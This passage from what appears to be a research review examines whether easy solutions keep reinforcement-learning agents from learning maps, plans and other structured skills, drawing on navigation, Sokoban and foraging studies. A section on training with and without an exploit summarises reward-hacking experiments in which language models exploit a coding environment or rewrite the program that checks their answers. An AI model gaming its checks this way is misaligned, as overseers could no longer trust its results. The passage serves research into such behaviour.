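Suppose the agent begins with $p=0.5$ and uses its map badly, so that $R_{\text{map}}=0.30$. If the easy strategy earns 0.90, the gradient is $0.25\times(-0.60)=-0.15$, and the agent becomes less likely to use the map. If there is no easy strategy and the alternative earns 0, the gradient is $0.25\times0.30=+0.075$, and the agent becomes more likely to use the map despite its poor skill.

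Now suppose that a fully mastered map would earn 0.95, slightly more than the easy strategy. If $p$ has already fallen to 0.01, the gradient towards using a mastered map is only about 0.0005, roughly 300 times weaker than the initial gradient away from using the map. The agent will also take a long time to master the map, because it uses it in only one episode out of a hundred.

To see whether the agent recovers, let its skill grow with practice:

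$$R_{\text{map}}=0.95-0.65\,e^{-n/1000},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes in which it has used the map. The map overtakes the easy strategy after about 2,600 such episodes. After every episode, $\theta$ changes by the gradient times a step size. This ignores the luck of individual episodes. The outcome depends heavily on the step size:

| Step size | Lowest probability of using the map | Episodes until the probability is back at 50% |
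|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44% | 28,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | about 190,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.02% | about 12.5 million |

In all three cases, the agent needs about 13,000 episodes of practice with the map before it returns to 50%. The cases differ in how often it practises. With the larger step sizes, the agent almost stops using the map before it has become any good at it. With a step size of 0.01, the agent takes about 59,000 episodes to learn the map well enough to earn 0.90, compared with about 3,200 when the easy strategy isn't available.

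The agent always eventually learns to use the map, because $p$ never reaches zero and every attempt adds some practice. But if training stopped after a million episodes, the easy strategy would seem to have prevented this in the last row of the table. It could really prevent it if the agent's skill faded between attempts, since the agent might then lose more skill than it gained. If the easy strategy earned 0.96, using the map would never earn more, so the map would not be worth learning.

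The example assumes that the two strategies share no skills, so the agent gets better at using a map only when it uses one. This is doubtful in navigation, where both strategies involve steering, avoiding obstacles and stopping at the goal. An agent that practised these skills under the easy strategy would also get better at the map strategy, and would recover sooner. A real agent can also add a little memory to a mostly reactive policy, rather than making a single choice at the start. The blind agents learned something better than wall-following, even though wall-following could have earned them a good part of the reward, which suggests that these differences matter.

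### A maze with a door

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how agents learn a better route when a longer one always works. Their agents had to reach a corner at the end of a corridor in a simple maze. They could always enter the corridor at its far end. In some episodes, an opening in the middle of the wall also allowed a shorter route. When closed, this section was pink, while all the other walls were white. The agents could see the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight, had a recurrent memory, and trained with PPO. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so only discounting made the shorter route more rewarding.

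Each agent trained with a fixed chance of finding the wall open. All of them soon learned the best route for when it was closed. Agents that found it open in at least 30% of episodes eventually took the shorter route almost every time it was available. Those that found it open in only 10% took the shorter route about half the times it was available, even 6 million training steps after they began to succeed. Liu and Borisyuk think these agents might have caught up with longer training, in which case they were only slower to learn the shorter route.

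The longer route may have contributed to the delay by providing a reliable reward, but lack of experience could also explain it. Agents that found the wall open in 80% of episodes needed about 2 million steps to reach a rate of about 90%. If all episodes were equally long, these agents had by then spent about 1.6 million steps in mazes with the wall open, while the 10% agents spent only about 0.6 million in all of training. Separating the two explanations would require giving agents the same amount of experience with the open wall and varying only whether the longer route was available.

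Taking the shorter route in this maze isn't good evidence that an agent has built a map, since it could learn to look for pink and go straight on if there was none. The shorter route also wasn't necessarily harder to find, because agents that moved at random reached the goal more easily when the wall was open.

Liu and Borisyuk also found that information about the agent's location appeared early in the recurrent layers and then stabilized, well before agents had learned to use the shorter route consistently. Agents can therefore have spatial information without having learned to take full advantage of it. Sensitivity to the pink wall depended more on whether agents used the wall as a cue than on how often they saw it. By the end of training, agents that usually found the wall open, and so seldom saw pink, were more sensitive to it than the 10% agents. This fits the idea in *Learning with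 a Mole* that training preserves information the agent uses.

### Training with and without an exploit

Recent experiments on exploits are more controlled, because researchers can add an exploit to a task or change how attractive it is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained language models to write code in an environment with an exploit. When the programming problems were easier, the models took up the exploit more slowly, used it less overall, and kept more of their performance gains. To check whether easier problems only delayed exploitation, the researchers doubled training from 400 to 800 steps. The rate of exploitation and the models' performance hardly changed.

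This resembles the worked example with the roles reversed. When honest work earns reward from the start, training reinforces it, and the exploit has less of an advantage. The result also shows that an early difference can persist despite further training. But the comparison varied the difficulty of the problems rather than the presence of the exploit, so models may also have performed better on easier problems for other reasons.

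An agent that uses an exploit may still be able to do without it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two language models arithmetic puzzles and told them they could rewrite the program that checked their answers. They used this exploit almost every time during training, but almost completely stopped when the researchers removed the hint at test time. The models had learned to use the exploit in response to the hint, much as models responded to superficial cues in *Spurious Tool Use*. However, a model that no longer cheats may still be worse at the puzzles than one that had to solve them throughout training, and the second premise is about this difference in skill.

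Other researchers have built environments that could measure it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses tasks with an added source of false reward, such as a button that gives 5 points per press. It trains one agent on the flawed reward and another, with the same learning method, on the true reward. It then reports how well each performs the intended task, separately from the reward it collects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) pairs six small language tasks with exploits that have their own reward. In a sorting task, a model can earn extra reward by copying the input, but a model that sorts perfectly gains nothing by copying.

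In both designs the exploit brings extra reward, so an agent that neglects the intended task may just be doing what earns the most. A test of the second premise would need an exploit that earns less than the mastered skill, as the easy strategy does in the worked example. Researchers could train agents with and without the exploit for the same number of steps, then continue training both groups without it. If the agents that had used the exploit learned the skill as fast as new agents, the exploit had only kept them from practising. If they learned it more slowly, the easy solution would also have changed the network in a way that made the skill harder to learn.

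## Why no clear map was found in sighted agents

An easy solution can explain why a sighted agent has no map only if the agent really has none. Wijmans and colleagues looked for a map in a sighted agent's memory in just one experiment, and some of its results suggest that the agent has a map while others suggest that it doesn't.

### The decoding experiment

The researchers took a ready-made agent from 2019 with a depth camera and a 50-layer network for processing the images. As with the blind agents, they trained one decoder to predict a floor plan from the agent's memory and another to predict it from the memory of an untrained network. They scored the predictions by intersection over union (overlap for short) and by class-balanced accuracy.

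| Source of the memory | Overlap | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

(The paper states that the untrained network did better on overlap, but prints the two overlap figures in the opposite order. The wording is probably right, because Wijmans and colleagues call the results mixed, and they would not be mixed if the trained agent had won on both measures.)

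Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free cells and its accuracy on the other cells. A decoder that gives the same answer for every cell scores 50%, so the untrained network's memory was barely better than no memory.

A decoder that has learned nothing can score higher on overlap than one that has learned something. Suppose that 42 cells out of 100 are free. A decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 42% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Another decoder marks 45 cells as free, 25 of them correctly. Its overlap is 25/62, or 40%, but it correctly classifies 60% of the free cells and 66% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 63%. These invented figures are close to the real ones, so the untrained network's lead on overlap may mean very little. However, Wijmans and colleagues gave the cells that were not free three times as much weight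 in training, which should have made their decoders less likely to mark every cell as free.

The trained agent's lead of 8.7 points in balanced accuracy suggests that its memory contained at least some information about the layout. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment is not convincing evidence either way, but that if sighted agents do have a map, it is considerably harder to decode than a blind agent's. The second conclusion depends on the comparison with the untrained network. The trained sighted agent's overlap was higher than the blind agents' (40.1% versus 32.5%), but the untrained network's overlap rose much more, from 12.5% in the blind case to 42.9% in the sighted case.

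One possible reason is that depth images show the shapes of nearby walls, and even a network with random weights may preserve some of this information. Another is that the floor plans were easier to guess. The researchers tested the blind agents' decoder in Matterport3D buildings, but they trained and tested the sighted agent's decoder in Gibson buildings because that agent had trained only there. The agents also differed in their networks and rewards, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sight.

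Wijmans and colleagues did not try a memory transplant between sighted agents, although transplants had provided the best evidence for the blind agents' maps. They considered it infeasible because sighted agents already navigate almost perfectly, which leaves a second agent no room to improve. But in the Matterport3D episodes they used to test the blind agents, the sighted agent of Ramakrishnan and colleagues had an SPL of 83.0, which is 17 points below the maximum. Transplanting the blind agents' memory had improved SPL by 13 points, so a transplant between sighted agents might have worked in these harder buildings.

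### Four explanations

There are at least four ways to explain the unclear result:

- **The map was blocked.** An easier solution kept the agent from learning to build a map that would have earned more reward. If so, the agent should learn to build one when researchers take the easier solution away.
- **The map was not needed.** It would have earned the agent no extra reward. If so, the agent should learn to build one when the task rewards it, even if an easier solution is still available.
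- **The map was sparser than a floor plan.** The agent may have remembered which places connect, for example, but not where the walls are. A decoder that looks for connections should then succeed where a floor-plan decoder fails.
- **The decoder missed the map.** The floor plan was in the agent's memory, and a better decoder should be able to recover it.

The conjecture about trivial solutions holds only if those solutions kept sighted agents from learning a map. But Wijmans and colleagues themselves suggest that the agents may have learned a sparser map, such as a "topological graph", which records places and the connections between them.

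### Navigating without a map

Some researchers in robotics and psychology have long held that a sighted agent doesn't need a map. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot often does better by sensing the world directly than by building an internal model of it. A stored model goes out of date when something moves, but the robot can look again to see where things are now.

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë similarly claimed that the world can serve as an external memory in human vision. Ryan and Cohen (2001) replied that people do store visual information about objects and the relations between them, and that this information guides where they look next.

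To look again at what is behind it, a navigation agent has to make 18 turns of 10 degrees. With the blind agents' discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduces the value of all future reward by about a sixth. A camera can therefore easily replace a memory of what lies ahead, but an agent that has to turn back would still benefit from remembering where it has been.

Research on insects shows how much an animal could do without a map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect that navigates between a nest and two feeding sites. Like desert ants, it relies on path integration. It stores the distance and direction from the nest to each site as a vector, and returns to a site by subtracting the vector to its current position from the stored one.

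If the insect reaches A and finds no food there, it can switch its goal to B, and the same subtraction points it straight from A to B. It never has to combine its memories of A and B, and it has no overall representation of the area.

The simulated insect also remembers landmarks and, for each one, which way to walk next. It doesn't store the order of the landmarks, so these memories don't form a graph. A simulated bee carried to a new place still found a familiar landmark by flying in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeding site and then searching.

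Cruse and Wehner argue that if such a system can reproduce the behaviour of real insects, there is no need for the more complex hypothesis that insects have a map. But this doesn't show which system insects use. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation for flexible navigation*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. They regard this as a requirement for a mental map made of vectors, and describe the existence of maps in insects as "highly contentious".

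A sighted PointGoal agent has much of the same information as the simulated insect. Like the blind agents, it always knows the direction of the goal, and its camera also shows nearby obstacles. However, a straight line to the goal is of limited use in a house, where the route may lead through a door on the opposite side of the room from the goal.

In *Visuospatial navigation without distance, prediction, integration, or maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) used an evolutionary method to train agents that had no memory. The agents had to reach a hidden circular patch in a square arena from random starting points. Each agent had only eight lines of sight, and along each one it could detect which of the four walls it was facing but not how far away the wall was. The agents' networks had fewer than 300 adjustable weights.

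The agents learned to reach the patch reliably, in two main ways. Some walked in straight lines and turned sharply when two corners of the arena appeared at particular angles. Others moved in loops that drifted towards the patch. When the researchers added information about distance, the agents walked almost straight to it.

Since these agents had no memory, they could not build a map during an episode. But the arena and the patch were always the same, so training could store the patch's location in the network's weights, as it did for the blind agents trained in a single building. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent can do without a map in an unfamiliar house. Govoni and Romanczuk suggest that animals have several ways of navigating and may use the less demanding ones when these work well enough. They do not argue against the importance of cognitive maps.

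### Problems that require a representation

In *Doing without representing?*, the philosophers Clark and Toribio (1994) called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires an agent to respond to something absent or merely possible, or to a property with no simple physical sign, such as whether an object is valuable. An agent can't deal with such things just by reacting to what it senses, so it seems to need something inside it that stands in for them. Some philosophers doubt that even these problems require internal representations.

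Blind navigation in an unfamiliar building seems to be a representation-hungry problem, because the agent can no longer sense a wall it touched 200 steps ago. Wijmans and colleagues support this with tests in which they shortened the agents' memory. Agents with only the current observation almost never reached the goal. In a single familiar building with fixed coordinates, a reactive policy is enough, so the problem is no longer representation-hungry in this sense.

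A representation-hungry problem doesn't necessarily require a map, though. A blind agent needs some record of walls it can't sense, but a list of dead ends or a trail of past positions might be enough. Clark and Toribio's argument helps explain why blind agents depend on memory, but not why that memory should resemble a map.

For a sighted agent, only part of the problem is representation-hungry. The agent can see the sofa in front of it, but not the dead end it left a minute ago. This suggests that it would remember a few facts about what is out of sight, such as which doors it has tried, and rely on its camera for the positions of the walls. It would then need some kind of map, but a less detailed one than the decoder was used to look for.

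### Mazes where a map would have helped

The view that sighted agents don't need a map is easier to test in a task where a map clearly helps. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) used such a task. Its agents had a camera and a recurrent memory, and had to find a goal in a maze. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a new starting point in the same maze, while the goal stayed where it was. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, so an agent that remembered the layout could reach the goal more often and earn more points.

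To detect this kind of memory, Dhiman and colleagues compared how long an agent took to find the goal for the first time with how long it took on average to return. If $\tau_i$ is the step at which it reaches the goal for the $i$-th time, and it does so $N$ times in all, the ratio is

$$\frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N-\tau_1)/(N-1)} .$$

For example, an agent that needs 300 steps to find the goal and then averages 100 steps per return has a ratio of 3. A ratio of about 1 means that having found the goal once doesn't help the agent find it again.

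When agents were trained and tested in the same maze, with a goal that moved between episodes, the ratio was above 1 on average. These agents could remember where the goal was but did not take the shortest paths to it. Their weights could store the layout of the maze, so their recurrent memory needed to hold little more than the goal's location and their own.

Agents that had trained in 1,000 different mazes did much worse. In 100 new mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable sign that the agents used what they had learned about the layout. They also tested the agents on two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In one, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and tended to go whichever way they were facing at the start. In the other, they took it 42.6% of the time, but the margin of 35.1 points is too wide to conclude much from this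 result.

A map would have earned these agents more reward, but they seem to have learned something easier. Their reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but not when it increased to 500 or 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned a general way of exploring that works about equally well in any maze. We would expect this if an easy solution had kept them from learning to build a map. The training mazes also contained "apples" worth 1 point each to encourage exploration, so wandering earned reward even when it didn't lead to the goal.

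But the agents may have found map-building too difficult. Unlike PointGoal agents, they did not receive their position or heading, so they had to work out their movements from the camera images before they could remember where anything was. Dhiman and colleagues removed the apples in some of the tests, which made no significant difference, but the agents had already learned to explore by then. A better test would remove the apples from training and give the agents their position. If they then learned to return to the goal quickly, researchers could put the apples back to see whether easy reward keeps new agents from learning this. Other sighted agents do hold spatial information in memory, so sighted agents do not always fail as they did in these mazes.

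### Spatial information in other forms

Dhiman and colleagues contrast two kinds of map from robotics. An occupancy grid, like the floor plans that the decoder had to produce, marks which parts of the space are free. A topological map stores as little as possible, often just places and the links between them. The two maps preserve different amounts of the geometry of the surroundings, which *Reinforcement Learning for Insect Navigation* (Lochner, 2024) calls geometric content.

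A graph can be much smaller than a grid. The decoder's grid had 9,216 cells (96 by 96), while a graph of a ten-room house only has to record the ten rooms and whether a door joins each of the 45 pairs. An agent with this graph could plan a route through the house and use its camera to steer around the furniture. But a decoder given only the graph could not reliably place the walls, because the graph doesn't record where they are.

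In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) proposes that bees have a similar form of memory, in which pictures of the landscape are stored with compass directions and form a network of places. This memory is much richer than the simulated insect's, but it isn't laid out like a floor plan either.

Researchers could look for a graph by training a decoder to predict the walking distance between two places the agent has seen. The pairs would need to be the same straight-line distance apart, with a wall between only some of them, so that the agent's sense of position would not be enough to predict the walking distance. The decoder should also do better than one given only the agent's path, since the path alone shows that some places are connected.

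A sighted agent's memory could also contain spatial information mixed with other information. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019) examined an agent that Yuke Zhu and colleagues had built two years earlier. The agent received images of its current view and its goal, and learned to move until the two matched. Its network produced 512 numbers for each combination of location, viewing direction and goal, and used them to choose an action.

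Muryy and colleagues could train a decoder to recover the agent's location from these numbers. But the numbers were not arranged like a map, in which places close together in the room would have similar lists and places far apart would have different ones. In a simulated bathroom, the correlation between how far apart two places were and how much their lists differed was only 0.09. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers compared only lists with the same goal and viewing direction. The network had grouped the lists mainly by goal, then by viewing direction, and only within those groups by location.

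The researchers also averaged the lists for two locations and used the decoder to find which place the average represented. If the lists were arranged like a map, the decoder should return the point halfway between the two, with errors that grow steadily as the locations move apart. A representation they had designed by hand showed this pattern, but the agent's did not.

These results show that location can be decoded even from a network that is not organized by location. They don't show what a sighted agent remembers about a new building, because this agent learned its rooms during training. The floor-plan decoder that Wijmans and colleagues used was complex enough to separate location from other information in some such networks, but a sighted agent's memory may also hold a lot about its current view, which would make the floor plan harder to decode.

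The decoder may also have been applied too late. Wijmans and colleagues tested it only on the memory at the end of each trip, when the agent no longer needed to know the way. The blind agents' floor plans could still be decoded then, but a sighted agent might discard information sooner because it can look again. A simple check would be to test the decoder halfway through the trip. In 2024, researchers decoded a floor plan from a sighted agent trained by a different method, so it is possible.

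### An experiment with graded vision

Researchers could separate the four explanations by training agents that differ only in how far they can see, for example with depth camera ranges of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 m. All the agents would have the same network, training buildings, reward and number of training steps. The agent with a range of 0 would receive blank images through its image network, which would make it blind without changing its design.

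Testing many levels of vision between blindness and full sight would be better than testing two or three, because strategies can change abruptly. When Govoni and Romanczuk gradually weakened their agents' information about distance, direct paths to the patch became rarer and then disappeared, even though these paths were still considerably better than the alternatives.

If the floor plans became harder to decode as the camera's range increased, this would fit the conjecture, because better sight makes it easier to get by without a map. It would also fit the view that better sight makes a map less useful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much a map helps at each range. They could train further agents that receive a map of the parts of the building they have already seen, updated as they move. A complete floor plan would be an unfair comparison, since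 no agent could build one on its first visit.

The tests would also need difficult buildings, with enough dead ends that even the agent with the best sight took longer routes than necessary. Researchers could then transplant memories between agents with the same camera range, and use decoders to look for connections between places as well as floor plans. The four explanations predict different results for an agent with good sight:

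| Explanation | Supplying a map raises reward | Transplanted memory shortens routes | Connections are decodable | A better decoder finds a floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by an easier solution | Yes | No | No | No |
| Not needed | No | No | No | No |
| Sparser than a floor plan | Little or not at all | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missed by the decoder | Little or not at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

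The real results would probably be less clear-cut, since an agent might store a rough map and still benefit from a better one. A positive result in the first column also wouldn't show whether the agent failed to build a map because an easier solution was available or because a map is harder to build from camera images.

Researchers could investigate this by taking blind agents that had learned to build maps, switching on their cameras and continuing their training. For comparison, other agents would have cameras from the start and train for the same total number of steps. If the initially blind agents kept building maps and ended up with more reward than the others, map-building would be learnable and worthwhile for a sighted agent, and early access to the camera would have kept the others from learning it. If the initially blind agents stopped building maps and lost no reward, they would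 no longer need the maps.

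## Planning and spatial skills that emerge without poor perception

Agents with good perception learn structured strategies in some tasks, so poor perception isn't the only thing that can rule out trivial solutions. Other experiments show that making a task harder doesn't always help. In one of them, agents that trained without an exploit learned worse skills than agents that trained with it.

### Plans in a fully visible puzzle

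*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The board is 8 by 8, with four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. At every step the agent receives the whole board, with each square labelled as a wall, a box, a target and so on, so its perception is close to perfect.

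The agent's design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Its recurrent memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers per square, and the agent updates this memory three times before each move. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained solved 97.3% of new levels after 250 million training steps.

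Guez and colleagues had found that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move. This suggests the agents use the extra computation to plan, but a complicated set of habits might have the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans in the agent's memory.

Researchers trained linear decoders to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The simplest decoders received only the 32 numbers for that square and had just 160 weights. They did far better than decoders that received the same square of the board itself. This is a weak comparison, because a single square of the board contains little information about the future. But when the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares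 together, the predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The paths' development also resembled a search. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked direct path with a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates, the decoded paths predicted its later behaviour better.

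### Changing the agent's plan

Decoders can find information that an agent never uses, which is one weakness of the evidence for maps in blind agents. Bush and colleagues addressed this by editing the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A decoder has 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding them to the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for a square pushes the memory towards that answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

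They did this in 200 levels where the agent could choose its own route and 200 where it could choose a route for a box. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar size.

| Layer of the memory | Agent's route: decoder weights | Agent's route: random numbers | Box's route: decoder weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
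| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers diverted the agent in about 30% of the levels where it had a choice of routes, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the memory around the short route. The results also varied widely between sets of random numbers. But in the third layer the differences are 71 and 76.5 percentage points, which is hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plans that the decoders read.

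This is better evidence than we have for the blind agents' maps because these interventions, unlike the memory transplant, changed a specific part of an agent's plan and led the same agent to carry out the changed plan.

Bush and colleagues also examined the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that the better the decoders could read its plans, the more it benefited from extra time before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked this benefit over a longer training run. The benefit appeared within 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve more of those without extra time.

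In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain sets of numbers in the memory each stand for one direction, and a high value at a square means a box there will move that way. The network's weights extend these values step by step into paths from the boxes and the targets. Where a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

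### What Sokoban resists

These results fit the general conjecture if Sokoban has no trivial solution, and its reward scheme suggests that no trivial solution would score well. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and another 10 when all four are in place, and it loses 0.01 per step, with a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose one agent places its boxes at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, while a hastier one places three boxes at the same times but gets the fourth stuck and wanders until the time limit, at around 120 steps. The first earns a discounted reward of about 4.9 and the second about 1.4, or 29% as much. In PointGoal navigation, by contrast, a wall-follower that always turned the right way would earn about 87% of what the blind agents earned.

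A reactive policy can solve Sokoban, though, because the board shows everything that matters, so memory isn't strictly necessary. Guez and colleagues trained two networks without memory that solved 96% and 92% of test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for the recurrent network. They learned much more slowly, and after 20 million steps they solved only 14% and 25%, compared with 80% for the recurrent network.

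The memoryless networks may even plan. Bush and colleagues trained one that passes each observation through 24 successive blocks of layers, and found that the decoded paths became more accurate over the first ten blocks or more. Editing these paths could redirect this agent too. The evidence is preliminary (in two of the four examples they show, the plan was still wrong after ten blocks), but it suggests that a network can do something like a search within a single time step. A reactive policy is therefore not always a trivial solution. Sokoban seems hard to solve with little computation, whether or not the agent has a memory.

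A puzzle such as Sokoban, in which hasty moves have permanent consequences, can thus rule out trivial solutions even for an agent that sees everything. But results from Sokoban don't show whether an easy solution would have kept the agent from learning to plan. Planning earns far more reward there than any simpler strategy, so we would expect agents to learn it whether or not easy solutions keep them from learning structured strategies in other tasks.

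The design of the network also matters. Guez and colleagues tried an LSTM whose memory was a plain list of numbers instead of a grid, and it solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps. It had the same puzzle and view of the board, but its memory wasn't laid out to suit plans made of neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

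### Foraging with a small window

Sokoban requires planning but no map, since the agent can always see the layout. Agents that see well but not far are more like sighted navigation agents. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained such agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, with a new layout in every episode. An agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the landscape. It also senses the items it carries and its levels of health, food, water and energy, and it earns reward by keeping all four levels above half. It eats cows, which run out locally, so it has to move between patches. Predators chase it when they see it.

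The agents first explored in widening loops and then went back to places where they had found food, often by direct routes. Across 7,978 decisions by five agents, they tended to choose patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and to avoid patches where they had met predators. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse and often got trapped in small loops.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then used linear decoders to recover an agent's position, relative to where it started, from its recurrent memory. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. This looks like a clear case of spatial memory in an agent that can see, and they describe it as emerging without any explicit model of the world.

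However, reward alone did not produce it. The agents also had to predict their own position during training, and a separate error term penalized wrong predictions. When the researchers removed this term, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. The agents still moved in much the same way and did just as well in small landscapes, but they earned less reward in large ones.

The large landscapes are the interesting case for the conjecture. If agents that keep track of their position earn more, this skill is worth learning, yet agents trained on reward alone don't seem to have learned it. An easier way of foraging may have kept them from doing so. But reward may instead have been too weak a signal, because these agents, unlike the blind ones, never received their position and had to add up their own movements over hundreds of steps before the result was useful. The position term could also have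 helped training in some more general way, and a linear decoder may have missed a memory of position stored in a different form.

An easy solution did come first in these agents' training, though it didn't last. Early on they stayed near the starting point for long periods, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "fishing". After about 20,000 updates they changed abruptly and began to travel farther, make tools and balance food against water. (The researchers' standard settings also remove many of the network's connections at step 20,000, so the timing may be partly their doing.)

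The researchers also restricted the agents' view to what lay in front of them, which made perception poorer without changing the task. These agents learned faster at first and began to travel long distances earlier in training. The researchers suggest that the smaller input may have been easier to learn from. They compared only behaviour and reward, so the results don't show whether a narrower view leads to better spatial memory.

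### A robot with several senses

*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studies PointGoal navigation on a real robot. The agent has far more information than a blind one. It receives colour images, a scan of distances from four depth sensors, and two estimates of its position, one from its wheels and one from a laser scanner. It trained with PPO in a simulator that imitated the robot's movements, and it reached 92.5% of its goals on the real robot.

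The 2023 decoding experiment gave mixed results for a sighted agent, but here a decoder recovered a floor plan of the 3 by 3 m area around the robot. The decoder worked in a building outside the training data, both in simulation and on the real robot. The floor plan falls short of a map in the sense used for the blind agents, because the robot's sensors cover much of that area at any moment. The errors were largest in the sensors' blind spot, which suggests that the floor plan depends more on current sensing than on memory of places the robot has left.

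Another decoder predicted where the robot would be over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds, with an average error of 0.77 m. When the decoder also received the goal and the robot's previous action at each step, the error fell to 0.44 m. The agent therefore has some kind of short-term plan. Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans. They describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot tried routes that a person could have seen were blocked. The robot always failed on one trip where the walkable path was much longer than the straight-line distance. Like the foraging agents, this agent was also trained on an extra task, predicting the direction and distance of the goal, so even these results may not come from reward alone.

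The most useful experiment for the conjecture is one in which Janny and colleagues erased the robot's memory at regular intervals. (They always erased it within 2 m of the goal, because otherwise the robot tended to stop too soon.)

| Memory erased | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Only near the goal | 100% | 63.3 |
| Every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9 |
| Every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9 |
| Every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9 |

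A robot that never remembered more than three seconds still reached its goal on 75% of trips, with 88% of its normal SPL. Blind agents limited to their current observation almost never reached theirs. The robot figures come from one building and no more than about 20 trips per row, so the difference between 85% and 75% is only a couple of trips. Still, they support the idea that a sighted PointGoal agent can earn much of the reward with hardly any memory. The robot failed on the other quarter of trips because it forgot where it had already looked and got stuck.

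### When removing an exploit makes things worse

The conjecture suggests that removing the easy solution could help agents learn missing skills. Monaci and colleagues report a case where this backfired. They studied image-goal navigation, in which the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of coordinates. At each step it has to compare the photograph with its camera view to work out which way to go. It succeeds if it stops within 1 m of the goal in at most 1,000 steps.

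The easy solution was sliding along walls. Monaci and colleagues trained some agents with sliding enabled and others with it disabled, each for 500 million steps in the same 72 buildings. In the agent they examined most closely, a small image network received the photograph and the camera image stacked together and learned to compare them from the navigation reward alone.

This agent reached 83.6% of its goals when trained and tested with sliding, and 31.7% when trained and tested without it. A drop is expected, since the task is harder without sliding. But the agent trained with sliding reached 54.6% when tested without it, much better than the agent trained only without sliding. After another 100 million steps of training without sliding, the agent first trained with sliding improved to 65.7%.

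(The paper's summary of this experiment calls "Sliding=True" the realistic setting. This is a slip, as the rest of the paper makes clear.)

To find out what the agent had learned from training with sliding, Monaci and colleagues transferred parts of it to new agents and trained these without sliding. The success rate was 38.5% with only the image network transferred and 6.1% with only the memory and decision-making parts, compared with 31.7% for an agent trained from scratch. Most of the benefit came from transferring both together, but it seems to have depended on what the agent had learned to see.

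The researchers also tested perception directly by freezing the image networks and training decoders to estimate where the goal photograph was taken relative to the camera. For the agent trained with sliding, 41.6% of the estimates were within 2 m and 20 degrees of the truth, against 31.9% for the agent trained without it. Training with sliding therefore improved perception, even though the setting affects only how agents move.

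Monaci and colleagues confirmed that agents trained without sliding kept getting stuck on the way to the goal. They conjecture that these agents therefore seldom reached the last few metres, where the goal comes into view, and had few opportunities to learn what a match between the two images looks like. This explanation fits the way the agents failed in tests. The agent trained without sliding usually ended the trip too early, more than 1 m from the goal, as one would expect if it couldn't recognize the place. The agent trained with sliding mostly ran out of time because it got stuck against obstacles.

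Stopping early might also be an easy solution. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so an agent that rarely finds the goal loses less by stopping early. If so, removing one easy solution left the agent with a worse one.

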